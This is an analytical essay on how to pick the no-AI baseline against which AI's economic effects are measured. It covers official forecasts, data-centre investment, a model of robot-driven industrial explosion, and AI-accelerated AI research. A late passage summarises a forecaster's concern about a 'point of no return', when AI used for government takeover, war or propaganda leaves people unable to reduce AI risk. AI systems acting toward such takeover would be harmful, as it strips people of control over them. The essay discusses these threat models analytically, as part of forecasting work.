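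The evidence behind these figures is weaker than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks businesses do and judge, one by one, whether they had been automated in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool reported, the machines' minimum lead drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. With the reported pace but different values of σ, the loss ranges from 57 to 134 percent of TFP growth. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half", which may refer to a broader measure of growth or to an earlier draft.

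The calculation also has a cotenability problem, which the paper acknowledges. It assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could use them for new tasks. But much of the reward for building a better machine comes from the new tasks it can do. Without that reward, engineers would have done less of this work or worked on different machines, so a baseline in which machines improve at their historical pace may grow too fast.

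### Official forecasts already include some AI

An analyst who doesn't trust the historical trend can use an official forecast instead. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a ten-year baseline, which projects the economy and the budget if tax and spending laws stay generally the same. The baseline therefore leaves out new legislation but includes new technology.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now includes AI in its growth forecasts. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. An earlier CBO forecast, from January 2026, lists the same effect among the factors supporting economic growth in 2027 and 2028, which it puts at 1.8 percent a year. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo by Gaudette and Moller (2026) for the think tank Third Way, reports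 that CBO expects AI to make total factor productivity grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade.

If that is right, growth without AI's contribution would be about 1.7 percent a year instead of 1.8, and the economy would be about 1 percent smaller after ten years. This small difference leads to two opposite mistakes. Suppose a researcher finds that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to growth. If she adds this to CBO's 1.8 percent, her forecast of 2.3 percent counts 0.1 points of AI's contribution twice. If growth turns out to be 2.2 percent (1.7 plus 0.5), someone who subtracts CBO's 1.8 percent will conclude that AI added only 0.4 points.

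Comparing one year's outlook with the next doesn't show AI's contribution either. CBO's growth projections for the years after 2026 are generally the same as they were in January 2025, because some changes raised them and others lowered them. As CBO expects more from AI, its baseline will include more of AI's effect, so the effect measured against that baseline will shrink, just as it does when later studies set a later freeze date.

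Gaudette and Moller partly avoid the problem in their own estimate. They take projected productivity gains from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and apply them using a workbook that CBO published in March 2025. They note that CBO's outlook from that time did not highlight generative AI. This makes it a reasonable choice for what they call an "AI-free baseline", although it could still include some of AI's effect through recent trends in investment and productivity. If they repeated the exercise with the 2026 outlook, they would first have to subtract the AI gain that CBO included.

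CBO attributes the 0.1-point gain to wider adoption of AI, so subtracting it from CBO's baseline gives roughly a full freeze. Much of the gain would remain in a capability freeze, which might therefore be hard to distinguish from the baseline for the next few years.

### What the gap in the 2026 survey measures

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the Forecasting Research Institute, seems to offer a direct comparison. The survey covered economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records, and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, while typical forecasts from government agencies and private companies were 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

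The gap of 0.5 to 0.8 points measures how much more optimistic the respondents are than official forecasters, for whatever reason, and not just the effect of AI. The respondents were forecasting growth with everything included, such as immigration, taxes, tariffs and wars. Someone who expects more immigration than CBO does will forecast faster growth even if they agree with CBO about AI. The official forecasts, including CBO's, also count some growth from AI. Suppose the gap is 0.5 points and AI adds 0.1 points to the official forecast of 2.0 percent. If the two groups agree on everything else, the respondents expect AI to add 0.6 points. If the respondents are 0.3 points more optimistic about everything else, they expect AI to add 0.3 points.

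The official figures also can't be compared directly with the historical 2 percent, because they are for the whole economy and the historical figure is per person. If the population grows by 0.3 percent a year, the official forecasts imply growth of about 1.7 and 1.4 percent per person, which is below the historical trend even with whatever effects of AI they include. The survey's 2.5 percent becomes 2.2 percent per person, only slightly above the trend. The survey's forecast therefore implies a sizeable boost if it is compared with the official forecasts, but almost none if it is compared with past growth.

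The survey's scenarios come closer to isolating AI's effect. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and economists expect growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. Because AI keeps advancing in all three scenarios, comparing the rapid one with the slow one estimates the effect of faster progress relative to slower progress, rather than to none.

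Even that comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect because, as with Shell's two scenarios, the worlds people imagine may also differ in other ways, such as regulation or conflict over computer chips. Asking people to keep everything else the same would reduce the problem, though that instruction is hard to follow when imagining 25 years.

Karger and colleagues separate AI's effect from the underlying trend for work, but not for growth. In the rapid scenario, experts expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and they attribute roughly half of the fall to AI. An ageing population would reduce the share even without AI. Anyone who assumed that the share would otherwise stay at 62 percent would attribute all seven points to AI. Asking experts how much of their growth forecast they attribute to AI would be more useful than taking the gap between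 their 2.5 percent and CBO's 2.0 percent, because each respondent would be comparing their own expectations with and without AI.

Other economists try to estimate directly how much AI adds to growth, based on which tasks it can do and how much it saves on each. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and the OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth. These estimates don't depend on whether growth without AI would be 2 percent or 1, but they mostly count savings on existing work. If AI's main contribution is to help people find new ideas after older technologies have stopped adding much to growth, the estimates would leave out much of it.

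### Growth without the data centres

In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of the US economy but accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of the year. Excluding those categories, gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. Newspapers repeated the calculation for months, and many people took it to mean that the economy would not have grown without AI data centres.

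The categories don't match data centres very well, because they include ordinary office software, telephone equipment and medical instruments but leave out the buildings, which statisticians count as structures. Even a perfect list of AI investments would not give the growth rate of a world without AI, because subtracting those investments from total growth doesn't show what the other components would have been without AI.

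Imports cause the largest distortion. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $100, and GDP doesn't change. Someone who removes only the investment still has the $100 of imports subtracted, which makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was.

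Suppose an economy grows from 1,000 to 1,015 units, and investment in data centres rises from 30 to 44. If 9 of the extra 14 units were imported, domestic production for data centres rose by only 5, and the rest of the economy grew by 10. Subtracting all 14 units from the growth of 15 would wrongly suggest that the rest of the economy grew by only 1.

Even those 5 units are not all additional. The electricians who wired the data centres might otherwise have wired apartment blocks. The data centre companies also borrowed money and used electricity, which can raise interest rates and power prices for everyone else, so without the boom some families would have bought houses and some factories would have expanded. How much other activity the boom displaced depends on how scarce workers and money were. In a deep recession, most of those electricians would have been unemployed, so the data centres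 would have displaced few other projects. If nearly everyone had a job, much of the work would have gone into other projects instead.

Furman wrote that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more, which might have made up for about half of what the boom added. The economy was growing at roughly 1.5 percent a year at the time. If investment in his categories contributed 1.4 points of that and other activity would have replaced half, growth without the boom would have been weak, at about 0.8 percent.

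Later estimates differ widely. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed roughly two fifths of growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related investment. Early in 2026, Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put that investment's contribution to 2025 growth at close to zero, because so much of the equipment was imported from countries such as Taiwan and South Korea. The estimates cover different periods and products, but much of the difference comes from how economists account for imports.

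Other effects work in the opposite direction. Rising AI share prices made many American households richer, and some spent more on holidays and cars. That spending would also have been lower without AI, but a calculation that removes only the investment does not account for this.

A contribution to growth also counts only the increase in investment, so taking out the 14 units in the example leaves data-centre investment at 30, as if companies kept building at last year's pace. In a capability freeze they would probably build less. If investment fell from 30 to 10 and the same share of the equipment came from abroad, domestic production would drop by about 7 units, and the economy would grow by 3 instead of 15, before any offsetting increase in other activity. This slump would come from the sudden end of a building boom and would pass as workers and lenders found other projects. A freeze that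 began this year would therefore look far more damaging after one year than after five.

These calculations also cover only the construction of data centres, not their use. A data centre adds to GDP while builders put it up and fill it with American-made equipment, even if nobody finds a use for its computers. If people do find uses for them, most of the benefit comes later, as higher productivity, and that is the part that could keep growth from falling below 2 percent.

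## Automated industry: what would grow anyway

Industrial capacity is the stock of factories, machines, robots, mines and power plants, and what that stock can produce in a year. It grew for two centuries before anyone used AI, and it would presumably keep growing if AI stopped improving. One could therefore argue that AI will make little difference to the physical world in the end.

The strongest form of the argument is that technology improves with or without AI, and each improvement lets people mine poorer ore, build cheaper power plants or automate more of a factory. A growing economy will eventually dig up the good copper deposits and cover the sunniest deserts with solar panels, though AI may make this happen sooner. On this view, anyone who fears that an AI-run economy would strip the planet is really objecting to growth.

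The effect of AI can be measured in *years brought forward*, or how much earlier the economy reaches a given level of output than it would in the baseline. If a copper mine opens five years early, it is fair to say that AI "only" brought forward growth that would have happened anyway. It is strange to say so if the mine opens two centuries early, and false if nobody would ever have opened the mine without AI.

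### How fast industry grows today

World energy use and raw material extraction have both roughly tripled since 1970, growing by an average of a little over 2 percent a year. Electricity is growing faster. The IEA forecast quoted earlier, of 33,600 TWh in 2030, implies growth of 3.6 percent a year, or 3.3 percent without data centres.

The number of industrial robots is growing even faster. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 4,664,000 in use in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier (*World Robotics 2025 report*, 2025). The total grew another 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million (IFR, 2026).

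| | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use, since 1970 | about 2% | 35 |
| World extraction of materials, since 1970 | about 2.2% | 32 |
| World electricity outside data centres, 2025–2030 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Industrial robots, 2025 | 9% | 8 |

Robot stocks can grow much faster in single countries. China Daily (2025) quotes the IFR's president as saying that China's robot stock doubled within three years, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024. Human workers made most of those robots, so fast growth in one kind of machine doesn't require advanced AI.

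American growth statistics also support the idea that capacity would grow without further AI development. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) finds that capital growth accounts for the largest share of the country's long-run economic growth, ahead of labour and better technology.

About 3 percent a year is a fair first guess for industrial growth in the baseline, though it is on the high side for energy and materials. The number of robots grows three times as fast, but robots can't make the rest of industry grow at 9 percent, because they are a small part of it and a factory full of robots still needs steel, electricity and people.

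### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes what might happen if factories no longer needed people. It divides the change into three stages:

- AI directs human workers. For example, workers could wear cameras and microphones and get advice on each step as they do it. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run firms would triple output, and former office workers would double the manual workforce.
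- Robots replace the human workers, including those who make robots. The number of robots can then compound, because each new factory helps to build the next one.
- Machines built on an atomic scale take over. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do, and the note suggests that the stock of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to the note. At the start of the second stage, with today's physical technology, a doubling might take about one year.

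Davidson and Hadshar get that figure in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake), so in about two years it could produce as much value as its capital is worth. Running factories through the night and having AI manage everything might cut this to a year or less.

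The other estimate starts from wages. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories would add to the cost, especially if builders had to hurry. This would raise the doubling time to a year or two, though cheap AI planning would shorten it again.

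Forethought labels the note as rough, and its appendix ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years", so the one-year figure is less certain than it looks. The comparison with manufacturing also leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories. The wage method values a robot's work at today's pay, but nobody would pay $240,000 a year for one robot's work if there were hundreds of millions of robots.

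### An economy that copies itself

Following the steel and electricity through the whole economy avoids both problems. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, did this in a series of posts that began with *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

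The latest detailed tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries, and the calculation uses 398 sectors. Binder asks how fast these sectors could grow if they needed no human workers and put everything they made into building more capacity. The answer is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the largest *g* at which some mix of sectors can supply all its own needs:

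x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every sector. A·x is what the sectors use up in production, such as the steel in a car. D·x is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B is the capital each sector needs for a dollar of yearly output, so g·B·x is the new capital that growth at rate *g* requires.

With a single sector, the equation becomes g = (1 − a − d) / b. If each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of other goods (a) and 5 cents of replacement equipment (d), 45 cents is left to invest. If each dollar of output also takes 75 cents of capital to produce (b), the growth rate is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60 a year. Because growth compounds continuously, output doubles every 0.69 / 0.60 = 1.15 years.

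These numbers are invented, but Binder gets a similar result from the real tables. If labour cost nothing and factories kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.61 a year. He then adds complications one at a time, and the table gives the doubling time in years after each step.

| Added at each step | Present factory hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
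| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumers get part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of replacing workers hardly matters in the second row because machine labour is so cheap. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works all year in place of people paid $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers, a figure based on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If robots cost ten times as much and workers took ten times as much computing to replace, the doubling time at present hours would rise to 2.1 years. A hundredfold underestimate of the computing needed is also within the range and would slow growth further.

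Construction slows growth because a half-finished factory produces nothing. A building that takes a year ties up the average dollar for about six months, since builders spend the money gradually. Binder assumes six months for structures and one month for equipment. The delay matters little in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, but in one that doubles every ten months, money tied up for two years could have quadrupled.

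Depletion would slow growth mostly through its effect on energy. If mines of every kind, including oil and gas wells, needed 20 times as much capital, the round-the-clock growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.17, and the economy would double every four years. Almost all of that slowdown comes from oil and gas. With present methods, building the machines and structures for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. The economy would double in about 1.4 years if nuclear power replaced fossil fuels, and in about 1.5 years if solar panels with four hours of batteries did. Four hours of storage can't power a grid through the night, as Binder has since agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

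Consumption has the largest effect. The last row assumes that people consume some of the growth as it happens, so the economy takes roughly twice as long to double. It would still grow 26 to 38 percent a year. The headline figure of one doubling a year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests nearly everything it makes.

Some of Binder's other assumptions are cautious. The tables describe factories designed around expensive workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if its builders chose methods suited to cheap machine labour. For example, they could leave out offices and use cheap equipment that wears out quickly.

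### Starting from today's economy

An economy that doubles every year would consist largely of construction, machinery and metals. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output, compared with 17 percent in the mix of industries that grows fastest, so the first machines would have to be used to make more machines.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* calculates how long this would take. Binder holds everyone's consumption at its present level and measures the economy's size by the output of electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. With present factory hours and no construction delays, utility output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2, and reaches eight times its present level after 7.7. Running all plants day and night would cut the first doubling to 2.4 years. With round-the-clock operation, half-year construction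 delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling again takes 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3.

Even these figures assume that AI can already do every job. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to that, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. A reader who reposted an interview with him (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

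Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. Jones and Tonetti's formula in the previous chapter keeps the number of people on the remaining tasks fixed. With machines infinitely good at 95 percent of the work and σ at 0.3, it has output rising only by a factor of 3.6. A lorry driver can't become a surgeon's assistant overnight, so the gain over a few years would probably fall between the two estimates.

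An older critique, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that models of explosive growth assume that doubling all the capital doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually fades. Binder's equation makes the same assumption, with 398 kinds of capital instead of one. The assumption is reasonable for steelworks, which companies can copy, but poor for good ore and convenient land, which nobody can make more of. Binder's depletion estimates suggest that minerals alone wouldn't stop the first few doublings, but they don't show that growth could continue at that rate indefinitely.

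The same essay argues that if the owners of capital spent everything on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty housing developments. Binder answers that countries and companies would keep reinvesting to keep up with their rivals. That is plausible for a government in an arms race, but less so for a company that has to sell its products to people.

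### Two worlds that hold opposite things still

Binder's calculation assumes the reverse of a capability freeze. He holds all other technology fixed and lets AI replace every worker. The table shows how the two scenarios relate.

| | Other technology stands still | Other technology improves |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stands still** | Growth fades as extra machines find no workers | Capability freeze: about 3% a year |
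| **AI replaces all workers** | Binder: one doubling a year, before consumption | Faster still |

Yearly doubling is in the bottom left of the table and 3 percent growth is in the top right, so the two differ in both AI and other technology. A proper estimate of AI's effect would compare two cells in the same column, so that only AI differs. In the right-hand column, AI would add more than the usual comparison suggests, because the world with AI would have improved solar panels and machine tools as well as robots.

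Technological progress outside AI doesn't necessarily help an economy copy itself faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* repeats the calculation for older input-output tables and finds that the American economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Engineers spent those decades saving labour, usually by adding machinery. When wages are high, a steel mill with five workers and a lot of equipment is better than one with fifty workers and little equipment, but it takes longer to pay for a copy of itself. So technological progress during a capability freeze might make industry richer per worker without bringing a self-copying economy any closer.

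### How many years AI brings forward

If output grows by a fraction *r* each year, it takes ln F / ln(1 + r) years to reach *F* times today's level. At 3 percent a year, output takes 78 years to grow tenfold. If AI made output double every year instead, this would take 3.3 years, so AI would bring tenfold output forward by about 75 years.

| Output compared with today | Years at 3% growth | Years if output doubles yearly | Years brought forward |
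|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 23 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 10 times | 78 | 3.3 | 75 |
| 100 times | 156 | 6.6 | 149 |
| 1,000 times | 234 | 10.0 | 224 |

How many years sooner AI gets industry to a given level of output depends on the level, so "AI brings industry forward by 75 years" means little unless it specifies the level, such as ten times today's output.

After ten years, output is 1.34 times today's level in the baseline and 1,024 times if output doubles every year. The growth that would have happened anyway then makes almost no difference to the estimate of AI's effect, which is 1,023 times today's output with a static baseline and 1,022.7 times with the dynamic one.

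The slow start greatly reduces the total. In Binder's version with present factory hours, utilities reach eight times today's level after 7.7 years and then grow at about 0.53 a year. Output reaches ten times today's level after about eight years and 27 times after ten years, far below 1,024 times. The baseline's growth of 0.34 is still only about 1 percent of the total increase.

All this applies only if AI causes explosive growth. If AI merely raised annual growth from 3 to 4 percent, output after ten years would be 1.48 times today's level instead of 1.34 times, so most of the increase would have happened anyway. The claim that AI only adds a little to existing growth is therefore true if AI turns out to have a modest effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect will be modest.

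The original argument gets stronger over centuries. Suppose physical limits stop all growth at 1,000 times today's output. An economy that doubles every year reaches that limit in ten years, while one that grows 3 percent a year takes 234. By year 300 both economies are at the limit, and AI no longer affects output.

A calculation about robots gives a similar result and relies less on invented numbers. Forethought calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body. If the number of industrial robots, now 5 million, kept growing by 9 percent a year, it would reach 100 trillion in about 195 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 24 years. Growth much slower than an industrial explosion would therefore reach the same scale if it lasted long enough, though industrial robots aren't humanoids and there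 is no good reason to expect 9 percent growth to last until 2220.

Even where both worlds end up at the same level, how fast they get there matters. If an economy takes two centuries to become 1,000 times as large, people have time to replace coal, open new mines carefully and change their laws. If the same emissions occurred within ten years, people would have time for little of that, although better AI might help them adapt faster.

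### Could 3 percent last without AI?

The claim that AI would bring growth forward assumes that the growth would have happened anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that growth of 3.5 percent a year for another century would make the world economy about 30 times as large, and quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the earth has enough of the resources we now use for that. It also calls sustaining 3 percent growth in a rich economy a "herculean task", and takes this as a reason to doubt much faster growth. The same difficulty also weakens the case for the baseline, because an industry that takes 78 years to grow tenfold at 3 percent a year would take 116 years at 2 percent and 231 years at 1 percent.

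Labour is the main constraint on growth. Binder explains that building more factories today makes little sense because there would be nobody to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. Total output grows at roughly the growth rate of the workforce plus the growth rate of output per worker. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. After that, 3 percent growth would require output per worker to rise by 3 percent or more a year, compared with about 2 percent historically in the United States.

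That would take new ideas, which are getting harder to find. The think tank cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Tenfold growth at 3 percent a year takes 78 years, so research effort would have to double six times, to 64 times its current level. If one worker in a hundred does research now, 64 in a hundred would have to do it by the end, unless the workforce had grown. Charles Jones also thinks growth may slow without a new general-purpose technology.

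Resources are a weaker constraint, but they limit slow growth too. At 3 percent a year, the economy is four times as large after 47 years, and with present methods it would have used up most of its oil by then, just as Binder's fast-growing economy would. Binder estimates that copper ore at the margin would contain about 0.37 percent metal when the economy had doubled and 0.15 percent when it had grown tenfold, compared with an average of around 0.5 percent today. Below about 0.1 percent, copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take at least a hundred times as much energy. Companies can replace most of the copper in cables and motors with aluminium, which is plentiful, and a slow-growing economy would have decades to make such changes. Copper scarcity is therefore more likely to change which materials companies use than to end growth.

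The labour problem could make the phrase "brought forward" wrong. If growth starts at 3 percent and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, to 2.94 percent, then 2.88, output levels off at about 4.4 times today's level. Under that baseline, an AI economy that grew tenfold would reach a level of output that would otherwise never have been reached. Output under steady 3 percent growth and under this decline differs by less than a tenth after 15 years, so nobody could tell from the next decade of statistics which baseline is right.

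### Better robots with the same AI

Robot bodies would probably keep getting better in a capability freeze. Motors, batteries and sensors improve for reasons that have little to do with AI, and their prices fall as factories make more of them.

Robots are held back by their limited ability to see and think, not by their bodies. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. But because they couldn't see or think, engineers had to program every movement in advance, so the arms were worth buying only for work that repeats exactly, such as welding the same car door all day. The alternative was to have a person control the robot, as people have done with remote manipulators for radioactive material since the late 1940s, but a robot that needs an operator doesn't save a worker.

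Progress in robotics today comes largely from AI. The training methods behind language models, applied to recordings of people steering robots, have produced machines that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A freeze on AI would surely rule out training a new model that can also wire a fuse box, even if the company selling the robot calls itself a robotics firm. AI and robotics are also becoming harder to separate. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's new five-year plan aims to redirect the country's AI research towards physical uses, with robots as the main driver of growth. An analyst who freezes AI but lets robotics continue on its recent path has probably left much of AI research running.

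A freeze on AI development at a fixed date would still permit a lot of automation. Companies could use the models of that date to control robots in many more factories, and they could keep buying the ordinary welding and packing robots that make up most of the 5 million. The Robot Report says the IFR sees room for robot demand in Chinese manufacturing to grow 10 percent a year until 2028. Some of those sales may depend on buyers expecting smarter software later, but most of the demand is for work that robots can already do.

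The freeze would stop robots from moving into new kinds of work, which matters more than the number of robots. Jones and Tonetti found this when they froze the list of automated tasks at its 1950 state and most of the later productivity growth disappeared. If robots can weld and pack but not repair the machines they work with, a factory with ten times as many robots needs many more repairers, so its growth still depends on how many people it can hire. The number of robots could therefore keep growing at 9 percent a year for some time in a frozen world without starting the loop in which robots build robots, because some of the steps would still need people.

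### Measuring takeoff by output

The same baseline appears in a debate about what counts as a slow or fast AI takeoff. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. But it was unclear what marked the end of a takeoff. AI Impacts, a research project, records a more exact definition from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

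The definition counts all output, whether or not AI contributed to it, so ordinary growth supplies a little of the doubling. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is 12.6 percent larger after four years, while doubling in that time takes growth of 19 percent a year.

This can decide whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow. A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into human output and AI output, and assumes that AI output triples every year and can fully substitute for human output. The table shows this example, with human output set at 100 when the first one-year doubling begins.

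| Growth of human output | Total four years earlier | Total when the one-year doubling begins | Growth over the four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101.2 | 200 | 1.98 times | Fast |
| 3% a year | 90.0 | 197 | 2.19 times | Slow |

In the top row, human and AI output are both 100. A year later, AI produces 300 and the total has doubled to 400. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was only 1.2, so the total didn't quite double over those four years, and the takeoff is fast. In the other row, human output grows by an ordinary 3 percent a year, so the total more than doubles over the same four years, and the takeoff is slow. AI develops at the same pace in both rows. Human growth above about 0.4 percent a year is enough to make the takeoff slow.

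The baseline matters this much only near the borderline. If AI output quadrupled every year, the takeoff would count as fast even with human growth of 3 percent, because the total would grow by a factor of only 1.67 over the four years. The post argues that even gradual AI progress may look sudden in economic statistics. While AI output is 1 percent of the total, tripling it adds only 2 percent to the economy, and hardly anyone looking at national accounts would notice.

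Automation would also make economic output hard to measure. Binder does not convert his results into GDP, because prices would change drastically if machines made nearly everything. He counts physical output instead, which he considers a better guide to capabilities such as military power. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

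Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objects to using GDP for this purpose at all. He cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, so either could come first, and he thinks the point of no return probably would.

Economic growth needs factories, products, customers and permits, all of which take years, while taking over a government or winning a war can be quicker. An AI system that cost $10,000 an hour to run might be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but still be worth using to advise a political faction. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, and it would then add little to GDP. In some scenarios people do the damage themselves, for example by using AI for propaganda until nobody can agree on what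 is true.

He offers a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in the world economy didn't clearly speed up until around 1850. Someone tracking only world output would have missed this shift in power until long after it was too late to prevent it.

A critic replied that the relevant measure was growth in the leading countries, not the world, because it had sped up well before growth in world output did. Britain's population, a rough guide to the size of its economy at the time, grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the five centuries before. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP. But he argued that the Europeans' lead was already secure by 1700, which he had chosen as the year when the acceleration was first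 becoming visible.

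## AI research done with AI: how much faster than without it

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so better AI helps them build better AI. The size of this speedup largely determines how sudden a takeoff would be. If researchers would need four years to reach some level of AI without AI's help, and AI makes their research five times as fast, they would reach it in about ten months. Both the four years and the fivefold speedup are defined relative to research without AI, which is becoming hard to observe.

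The baseline for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research has to be a world where researchers keep improving AI without AI's help. A capability freeze can't serve as this baseline because AI makes no progress in a freeze, so any real progress would be infinitely faster.

### The progress multiplier

The *progress multiplier* is the number of months of research without AI that equal one month of research with it. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, a fictional company has a multiplier of 1.5 by early 2026, meaning that it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without.

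The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. It leaves out progress from buying more chips, which is the other half of AI progress according to the scenario. It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so a tool that only helps them type faster hardly changes it.

Suppose that without AI, better algorithms would halve the cost of training a given model every year. With a multiplier of 2, the cost falls to a quarter in one year instead of two. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on chips, whose contribution stays the same. If chips and algorithms contributed equally before, doubling the contribution from algorithms makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

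A high multiplier also doesn't mean that progress can go further. *AI 2027* gives an example in which a multiplier of 100 cuts the time it takes for the cost to halve from a year to 3.65 days, but the cost might halve only five to ten times before researchers reach the limits of what algorithms can do. Unassisted researchers would reach the same limits in five to ten years.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes the baseline in two slightly different ways. In one, the leading AI project is not allowed to use AI to speed up its algorithmic research. In the other, it is not allowed to use "post-2024 AIs", so its researchers keep the chatbots and coding assistants of 2024. In late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies guessed that AI was already making their companies' research 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. If 1.1 is right, research that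 is 5 times as fast as it would be with 2024 tools is 5.5 times as fast as it would be with no AI.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper, compares future software progress with its recent pace, which includes any help AI was already giving. Using a more recent pace as the baseline in each new study would make the speed-up seem to shrink, just as moving the freeze date does.

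### From a multiplier to a takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long each step towards superintelligence would take researchers working without AI and with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work and simulate the time that remains. The table shows their median estimates, starting from an AI that outperforms the best human coders.

| Step | Time without AI | Multiplier during the step | Time with AI |
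|---|---|---|---|
| From best coder to best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| To an AI researcher far better than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

The 4 years in the first row apply only if the coder isn't already as good as the best researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that it is. An error in the second column carries over to the last one. If the middle step would take people 38 years instead of 19, it would also take twice as long with AI. The 80 percent range for the last step without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the two months are little more than a guess. According to a disclaimer from December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

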